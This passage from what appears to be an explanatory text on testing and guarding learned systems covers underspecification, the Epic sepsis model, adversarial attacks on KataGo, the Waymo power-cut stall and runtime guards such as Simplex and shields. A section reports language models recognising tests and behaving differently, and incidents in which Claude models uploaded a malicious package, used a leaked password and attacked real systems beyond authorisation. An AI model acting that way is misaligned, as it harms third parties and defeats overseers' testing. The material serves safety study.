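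A fleet of 100 aircraft making 1,000 runs a day in total would leave the permitted strip about four times a year, instead of once in nearly three years. The failure rate would be higher than average at airports with more wet nights. If one run in ten at an airport took place on a wet night, the rate there would be about one in 1,000.

### Accidental cues

Training encourages a network to use any image feature that helps predict the answer, even one unrelated to the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink strongly predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs. It was equally predictive in test photographs from the same source, so a network that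 ignored it would have scored lower. In real use, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before any doctor has marked the lesion.

The taxiing network might make a similar mistake by measuring the aircraft's position from the grass verge. If the verge is 15 metres from the centreline at every airport in the training data, this method works at those airports but misjudges the position at an airport with a wider taxiway.

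### Equal scores, different networks

Even when the data contain nothing misleading, they may not determine which of several solutions the training procedure finds. If every training image shows both the painted line and the verge, a network can use either, and a test on similar images can't tell which. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. To measure it, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on badly corrupted versions:

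| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about 24 times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Larger networks trained on far more images did much better on average, scoring 55.5% on pixelated photographs. Their accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

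D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a medical system. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only by chance, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two of the networks estimated their own certainty about equally well with the four familiar types of camera but differed clearly with the fifth. Only 287 photographs came from the new type, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

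Underspecification is another reason test results may not hold after retraining, but it also gives engineers an easy way to look for inputs that the network handles badly. If two copies classify the same image differently, at least one of them is wrong, and engineers can tell this without knowing the right answer. Pairs of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. A team building a taxiing network could train a few copies, run them on recordings from many airports and look first at the places where their estimates differ most. Agreement is weaker evidence that the copies are right, since all of them may have learned to use the verge.

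Conditions also drift while the program stays the same. Paint fades, airports replace yellow lamps with white ones, and the camera's lens collects scratches. Each day's images look much like those of the day before, so the change is easy to miss. If wear doubled the failure rate every year, a network that started at half the limit would reach the limit after one year and four times the limit after three.

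### What theory promises about new conditions

Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound on how much worse a trained program can do in new conditions in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is more than 3 metres to the left of the line. If S stands for the old conditions, T for the new ones and h for the network, then

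error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ

- The error on S is the share of wrong answers that h gives in the old conditions. Ordinary tests measure it.
- The term ½d measures how different the two sets of images are for networks of this design. Any two such networks disagree on some share of the images from S and some share of those from T, and ½d is the largest possible gap between these shares.
- The term λ is the combined error, on S plus T, of the best single network of this design.

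The proof compares h with the best single network, h*. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than in the old conditions, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½d gives the bound.

A team can estimate d from wet-night images without knowing the aircraft's true position in any of them, because d only compares networks with one another. Nobody can measure λ in advance, because it depends on the right answers in the new conditions. A team that had enough of those answers could measure the network's error directly and wouldn't need the bound.

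λ can be large even when the images look exactly as before. Suppose a maintenance crew remounts the camera one metre further along the wing. An image that used to mean 3.5 metres to the left now means 2.5 metres, so no single network can be right about both installations. Looking at the images alone would give no warning.

The bound is also too loose to certify that failures are rare. If some pair of networks disagrees on 2% of daytime images and 30% of wet-night images, ½d is at least 0.28, so the bound allows an error rate of at least 28% on wet-night images even if the true rate is tiny. The theorem is more useful for checking arguments. Someone who says that a new airport is "similar" to the old ones is claiming both that its images look like theirs and that the same image would have the same correct answer at either, and each claim needs its own evidence.

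### A sepsis alarm in other people's hospitals

The same kind of change in meaning affected a widely used medical program. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Learned programs much simpler than neural networks can therefore also fail in new conditions.

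Epic had plenty of data for its sepsis model, which was based on 405,000 patient encounters according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guesswork. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Patient Safety Solutions adds that the model raised an alert for 18% of all patients, that only 12% of the alerts were right, and that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

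The main cause was how Epic defined a correct answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict when doctors would respond to sepsis. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection, much as the skin network used the ink. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but that this definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

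Results in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

The share of alerts that are right can also change when the model's accuracy doesn't. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 70 had sepsis. The model caught 23 of them and raised about 158 false alarms, so about one alert in eight was right. In a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model would catch about 7 and raise about 167 false alarms, so only one alert in 26 would be right.

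Epic released a second version in 2022, based on decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the first version in each. But hospitals still can't copy one another's settings, because the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Even then, at most about a quarter of the alerts were right. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

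### Opponents who choose the situation

People, unlike weather, can deliberately search for a network's weak points. A clear example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

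The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones that the attacker can capture. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Human experts have used the same trick to beat several superhuman programs. Strong players don't normally play this way, so KataGo's long record of wins didn't reveal the weakness.

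An earlier attacker had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, so Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker, which found the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of its games. In the second, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender resisted nearly all the attacks from earlier rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power beat it in 81% of games. The third defence replaced the network with one of a different design, which also lost to ring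 attacks.

These defences made attacks harder, particularly when the defender had more time to search. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would find no harder to counter than the original. The programs had learned to resist particular examples without learning the general idea. Resistance to known attacks is therefore weak evidence of security. It is more informative to measure the resources that an attacker who is free to adapt needs for a new attack, as Tseng and colleagues did.

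A failure rate per run also means little when somebody chooses the conditions. A false line across the grass might appear in one ordinary taxi run in a billion, but a saboteur can paint one before the next run. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can hide a fault in it that no efficient test of its outputs will find. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore needs to control the training as well as see test results.

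### A fleet in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also sometimes send requests to remote workers to confirm that a decision is safe. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the requests arrived together, a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. The mobile networks that connect the cars to the remote workers also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

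SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars, including at least 63 that people had to retrieve by hand. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's favorable crash statistics would not include these delays.

A small change can have this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask for help once every five hours. That makes five requests a minute, which ten workers can easily handle if each request takes a minute. If a power cut makes requests five times as frequent, 25 arrive every minute, the workers answer ten, and 15 more cars join the queue each minute. A test of one car at one dark junction would never reveal the queue, because it depends on how many cars ask at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's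 law school, points out that some of the taxis also blocked one another. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and later updated its whole fleet so that cars account for regional outages and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. At a public hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described better training for its emergency hotline and a new way of ranking urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote worker handles, or when it would have more capacity. Outsiders need that information to judge whether the next large power cut would cause the same queue.

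### Models that behave differently in tests

General-purpose language models, unlike the taxiing network, receive enough context to distinguish many tests from real use, and they may behave differently in what they take to be a test. Moving from testing to use is then itself a distribution shift, and running more tests doesn't remove it. Suppose a model does something harmful in one real task out of 1,000, but never in a test that it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of one in 5,000 if the model recognises 80% of tests, and zero if it recognises all of them.

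Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models were scored in the same way as the sepsis alarm, by the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

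A set of questions that works well with one model can leave another close to guessing, so Li and colleagues chose the questions for each model separately. They also found that 11% of the variation in the ratings depended on which model had written the record, and they corrected for this only partly. Every judge rated Claude's records as the most like real use.

The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues also review one set of experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of runs, and work by several teams that changed models' behaviour in safety tests by altering the internal activity associated with test awareness. So in at least some models, recognising a test causes them to behave differently.

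The opposite mistake, treating real computer systems as part of an exercise, can be worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had done this. The models were doing cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve a secret text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target.

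*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. The later assessment largely withdrew this explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often. It did not upload the package to PyPI when it received an unmistakable message that the system was real.

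Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and it didn't find a single cause. Training may have contributed. Much of it takes place in simulations, so the conclusion "this is a simulation" was usually right during training, and the models may have applied it where it was wrong. The case also resembles underspecification. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more useful, so Anthropic released it, a choice it now considers a mistake.

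Tests before release had missed the problem because none combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests, along with monitors that can halt a run, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating independently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The experiment therefore shows that the newer models behave better in simulations, but not how they would behave on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after British government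 testers had deliberately given it access. Correct configuration alone would therefore not have prevented every incident.

### Choosing what to test

In most of these cases, someone could have identified the condition that caused the problem beforehand. Hospitals were known to record sepsis differently, and a city on an earthquake fault can expect a large power cut. The objection is therefore a better reason to choose different tests than to give up on testing.

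A team should start from the hazard and list the conditions that could cause it, because sorting the data it already has can hide what is missing. A million daytime recordings sorted by airport and hour can fill every category and still include none made at night. The hazard here is that the aircraft leaves the 10-metre strip, which happens if the network finds no line, follows the wrong one or misjudges the distance. Rain, snow, worn paint and a dirty lens can hide the line. Tar seams, wet reflections and traces of an old marking can look like it. A bent camera mount can make the distance estimate wrong. Pilots, ground crew and others who have seen things go wrong can add to the list. Only then should the team check which conditions it has data for.

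Conditions can also cause trouble in combination. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, too many to test on a real taxiway. But six well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of conditions in all four arrangements (both present, both absent, and each without the other). Testing these six is a first check for pairs that cause trouble together, though it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

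Each condition then needs its own result. If the team splits the allowed failure rate equally between wet nights and all other runs, the program can fail once in 2,000 runs on wet nights. A passenger who boards on a wet night may not accept that rate, so the team should set a maximum failure rate for each condition as well as for the average.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that suit this work. A team can score existing data separately for each subgroup, as they did for skin types. It can collect or create data that differ in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. Or it can change one thing about a single input and check that the output changes only as it should. To run this third test on the taxiing network, a team would simulate the same position with a dry and a wet surface and check that the estimated offset is the same in both.

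Lists of conditions leave gaps, so the team should also search for failures. A search program can vary the simulated weather, light and markings, keep the conditions that bring the aircraft closest to the 10-metre limit, and vary those further. If sabotage is possible, someone should also attack the network, and be free to change the attack after each repair. If a search finds no failures, the team should report how much effort went into it, because a weak search gives little evidence of safety.

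Some data should be kept out of training in whole blocks, such as an entire airport or an entire winter. If a team instead shuffles its images and sets aside a tenth of them, almost every test image will closely match a training image taken a moment earlier on the same taxiway. The test then measures how well the network does at airports it has already seen. Holding out whole blocks comes much closer to measuring how it does in conditions it hasn't seen. But when the blocks are airports, the sample size is the number of airports, however many runs each one supplies. If the network does well at ten randomly chosen airports that it never trained on, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would do badly at no more than about 26% of similar airports.

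The permitted use should exclude any conditions the tests don't cover. If the aircraft's operating conditions rule out wet nights, its failure rate returns to one in a million, but a pilot has to steer in one run out of every thousand. A rain gauge and a clock are enough to apply this rule, and a detector for unfamiliar images may help with conditions that are harder to measure. Such a rule also has to fit how the program is actually used. Waymo's rule for dark junctions was adequate for a few cars at a time, but nothing limited its use to a few cars.

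Conditions that nobody listed will still occur. There may be infinitely many, as Ricque argued, but the team can estimate how often they occur using a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next run brings a kind of condition never seen before is roughly the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once so far, divided by the number of runs. If reviewers find five such kinds in the logs of 100,000 runs, that chance is about 5 in 100,000, or 50 times the permitted failure rate. Even if the network never failed in familiar conditions, the aircraft would have to get through at least 49 out of 50 encounters with new kinds of condition safely, and it can't rely on the network alone for that.

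## Guarding the network with something simpler

Engineers who can't prove that a network is correct can still limit what it does. They let the network steer the aircraft and add a guard, a simpler component that monitors the network while it runs and overrides it when the aircraft is about to break a safety rule. If the guard is small enough to verify, the safety proof doesn't need to involve the network's weights.

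Chambers recalls that in the 1970s a safety authority wrote separate "abort" programs for computer-controlled chemical reactors. An abort program detected a reactor's well-established dangerous states and moved the reactor to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. It overrode the control software, which another team had written. Chambers writes that these programs were primitive by today's standards but very effective.

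### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, generalized the idea in 2001 and called it the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the approach using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast one inside a small verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The component then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program, and even if a person sorting by hand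 takes its place.

This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. A steering command is harder to check, since nobody can tell from "three degrees left" alone whether it is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether the simple controller could still recover if the aircraft carried out the command. If it couldn't, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system accepts it, even though it may not be correct.

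Sha's example from industry is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

The design works only if the simple part is always available. Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that it always runs in time, and that it still functions under every fault the design allows for.

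### A safe region for the taxiing aircraft

To decide when to intervene, a guard needs a safe region, which is a set of states. In every state in the region, the safety rule holds and at least one available action keeps the system in the region. Checking the rule alone isn't enough, because a system can obey it and still be about to break it unavoidably. For example, an aircraft 9.9 metres from the centreline, moving fast and pointing outwards, obeys the 10-metre rule, but no command can stop it from breaking the rule a moment later.

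For the taxiing aircraft, the safe action can be to straighten the wheel and brake. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees away from the line. The brakes take up to a second to act and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while braking. Of those 35 metres, 35 × sin 5°, or 3.05 metres, are sideways. If the measured offset may be wrong by 1 metre, the guard has to act before the aircraft is 5.95 metres out. In general, an aircraft that points outwards is in the safe region if

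|p| + e + (vt + v²/2a) sin θ ≤ 10

where p is the measured offset, e the largest possible error in it, v the speed, t the delay, a the deceleration and θ the angle away from the line. (An aircraft that points inwards needs a similar check for the far side.)

Braking always keeps the aircraft in this region. As the aircraft slows, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it covers, so its predicted final offset never grows. Once it has stopped, it stays where it is. This short proof works for any network.

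Whether the guard works depends on the brakes. If a wet surface halves the deceleration, the aircraft needs 60 metres to stop and drifts 5.2 metres sideways. A guard that assumed dry tarmac and braked at 5.95 metres from the line could let the aircraft end up more than 12 metres from it.

### One control cycle

Suppose the guard checks the network's command ten times a second. It measures the aircraft as 5.9 metres out. The speed and angle are the same as above, and the network's command would leave the aircraft's heading unchanged.

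1. Predict. In the next tenth of a second, the aircraft would move 1 metre forward and 0.09 metres further out.
2. Compare. From there, the formula gives 5.99 + 1 + 3.05 = 10.04, which is outside the safe region.
3. Override. If the guard brakes now, the formula gives 5.9 + 1 + 3.05 = 9.95, which is inside. It discards the network's command and brakes.
4. Recover. The guard returns control when the aircraft is well inside the region again, say less than 4 metres out. If it used the same limit for taking and returning control, the two could alternate several times a second. If the aircraft has come to a halt, a pilot takes over.

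The backup can do more than brake. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that even the backup controller doesn't need its own proof. In each cycle it must supply a complete plan for reaching safety after the next command, and the guard checks that plan. If the check fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks fly groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes give unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The check still relies on a model of how the aircraft move.

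### Shields

A shield is a guard that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, ideally one that still serves the task. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for laboratories in which AI systems run experiments with robots, uses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The shield enforces the rule

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e⁻ᵞᵗ after time t, so it never reaches zero. In each cycle, the shield calculates the permitted command closest to the one the AI system wanted. If that command was already safe, nothing changes.

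For the aircraft, let h be the distance left before the 10-metre limit and γ be 0.5 per second. The aircraft may then drift outwards at up to 2 metres per second with 4 metres left, and at up to 0.5 metres per second with 1 metre left. At a taxiing speed of 10 metres per second, the lower of these limits allows an outward angle of 2.9 degrees. But an aircraft can't change its heading instantly, so a usable h has to account for heading and speed as well as distance. Finding an h for which a permitted command always exists is often the hard part.

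Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that shields take time to check every action, and that the nearest safe action may be a poor one for the task. Their system, FEARL, does as much of the checking as possible before the robot is switched on. It splits the robot's program into a large model and a small network with two layers of 32 units. The large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to the small network. The small network also receives measurements from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action.

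Only the small network needs verification. The property has to hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so it doesn't matter what errors the large model makes. In simulated tasks, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's input range, and a shield covers the rest.

Because the method relies on sampling, "certified" means only that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified range is unsafe. That 0.5% is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's time, so a robot could spend most of its time in the unsafe part.

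With the shield on, the simulated robots had no safety violations, and the shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. One robot's success rate still fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues also tested a real robot indoors. It collided in 27.8% of attempts without the shield and in none of 18 attempts with it. The improvement is large, but 18 attempts are too few to rule out a collision rate of 15% with the shield.

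### The guard also has to see

The guard uses a measured offset to check whether the aircraft is in the safe region, so if that measurement is wrong, the guard will give the wrong answer even if its logic is correct. If the network misjudges the offset by 11 metres and the guard uses the same estimate, the guard treats the aircraft as being on the centreline. A guard that uses the same camera with different software is somewhat better, but glare or a dirty lens can still cause errors in both the network and the guard.

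Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a guard that engineers at Collins Aerospace built for a taxiing problem set by Boeing. It has three ways to estimate the distance from the centreline:

- adding up the velocities that a satellite receiver reports
- finding the line in camera images with conventional edge detection
- adding up the accelerations that the aircraft's inertial sensors measure

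A selector uses the estimate rated most reliable, and another component orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated these two components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. In demonstrations, they deliberately used badly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images but made to steer at four in the afternoon. The guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

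The order to slow down is meant to avoid needless halts, since an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft in the example would drift only about 1 metre sideways while stopping, so it could go 8 metres out before the guard had to halt it. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover.

Inertial position estimates work only for short periods, because a constant error of just 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. To limit such drift, Cofer's design uses the camera estimate to reset the satellite one, and either of them to start the inertial one. This is sensible, but the error from a misread line can then spread to all three estimates, so they are less independent than the number of sensors suggests.

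The network may still be needed even if the guard can measure the aircraft's position, because guarding is easier than steering. The guard can tolerate an error of a metre or two and can order a halt when its estimate is uncertain, whereas steering requires a good estimate all the time. If the guard's estimate is good enough for steering too, the team should steer with it and remove the network.

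### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A guard can also watch for images unlike those in the training data, on which the network's estimates are least trustworthy. A typical detector records the network's internal activity on training images, then raises an alarm when the activity on a new image is far outside the usual pattern. Cofer's guard uses such a detector to decide when the network may take over again after a temporary slowdown or halt. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines monitoring with a statistical analysis of a similar network, to help meet European guidelines for certifying such systems.

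Consistency checks can detect errors without a model of what is familiar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts one from satellite navigation. A receiver with more satellites than it needs can test whether all their signals are consistent with one position. Similarly, a network that locates several features in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each provides more information than the position calculation needs, so large inconsistencies reveal an error. But if the network follows the wrong line, all the points along it may be perfectly consistent, and the check can miss the error.

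Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs well in every situation from familiar examples alone. The simplest case is when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a light haze appears in 5% of familiar images. If it also appears in 90% of unfamiliar images, the detector should probably flag it, but if it appears in only 1%, flagging it would mostly cause false alarms. The training images are the same in both cases, so no amount of them can show whether the detector should flag haze.

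Fang and colleagues also proved that, even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the unfamiliar inputs could be anything and the detector has limited flexibility. Their proofs that detection can be learned require limits on the unfamiliar inputs and a rich enough set of possible detectors. Detectors can therefore still be useful, but a team has to say which unfamiliar conditions its detector is for, such as fog, snow and a dirty lens, and test it on them.

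An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous, and a familiar one isn't necessarily safe, as the example of the remounted camera showed.

False alarms can also make a detector unusable. At 3,000 images per run, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary image in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm in about 26% of runs, if the mistakes were independent. In a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day, a guard that needlessly halts the aircraft in 1% of runs would do so ten times a day. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 runs, the fleet needs a halt only once every ten days. Crews who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the guard or switch it off.

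### When the network and the guard fail together

Suppose tests support a claim that the network makes at most one dangerous error in 10,000 runs, and that the guard misses 1% of these errors. If the two fail independently, the aircraft leaves the permitted strip in at most

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of runs, or one in a million, which is exactly the limit. This is why guards are so attractive. It takes 30,000 clean runs to support the claim about the network, compared with 3 million for the whole requirement.

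Now suppose that 5% of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the guard, such as low sun shining into the camera they share. The guard misses all of those and 1% of the others:

0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000006

The failure rate is now about six in a million runs. Even if the guard caught every other error, the shared cause would still produce five failures in a million, so improving the guard's performance on those other errors barely helps. If the guard missed only 0.5% of the other errors, the shared cause could account for at most about 0.5% of the network's errors.

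It is hard to show that the share is so small. To establish with 95% confidence that the guard misses at most 1% of dangerous errors, the team needs to see it catch about 300 of them without missing any. At one error in 10,000 runs, collecting that many would take about 3 million runs, as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can get errors faster by feeding in false estimates, but a test run on a clear morning doesn't include the low sun, so it measures how well the guard works in good visibility.

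A better test starts from conditions in which the network really fails. The team can search for these in a simulator and in recordings, then check what the guard's own sensors would have reported in each. This won't give an exact percentage, but it can reveal shared causes of failure while there is still time to add a sensor without the same weakness.

### A proof for every action

Some researchers want to guard far more capable AI systems in a similar way. In 2024 a group that included David Dalrymple and Steve Omohundro described an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification that defines the effects to avoid, and a verifier that proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

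In one version, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the AI system has to supply the proof. If it proposes a plan for running a power grid, for example, it must also provide a proof that, in the world model, the chance of a blackout stays below a stated limit. A small program checks the proof. If the check fails, the plan doesn't run and a simpler controller stays in charge. As in Sha's sorting example, nobody has to trust the system that produced the answer.

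AI systems can now supply such proofs about software, as Anthropic showed with compiled code. The checker works just as well for plans about power grids or medicines, so the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification.

ARIA, a British government research agency, built its Safeguarded AI programme around this approach. It planned to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems, with safety guarantees like those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The work covered tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to help experts build the models, and applications.

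The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme would expand its tools instead of paying for specialised AI systems that could use them. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA expects its current open call to fund only a few projects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Code and chips are designed objects with exact descriptions, so they need much less of a world model than a power grid or a hospital.

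### Dickson and Omohundro on modelling the world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as one of the two most substantive critiques of the approach. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

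The objection is stronger for living things. If a machine that makes DNA had to come with a proof that its products can't harm anyone, Dickson says, this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The virus simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

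Omohundro replies that engineers have built millions of reliable bridges without simulating every atom. They use equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know when each applies. A proof doesn't need a full simulation either. For example, the energy of an ideal spring is constant, which limits how far it can stretch, however long it oscillates. The safe region for the taxiing aircraft relies on the same kind of argument.

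Omohundro proposes an easier specification for a machine that makes DNA. The machine would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved authority, and its hardware would erase its own keys if anyone tampered with it. It wouldn't have to predict whether a sequence is harmful, which largely avoids Dickson's simulation problem. But the proof would show just that the machine makes only approved sequences, and experts would still have to judge which sequences are safe. Some of the inspection problem would also remain, because buyers would have to trust that the factory built the hardware as described.

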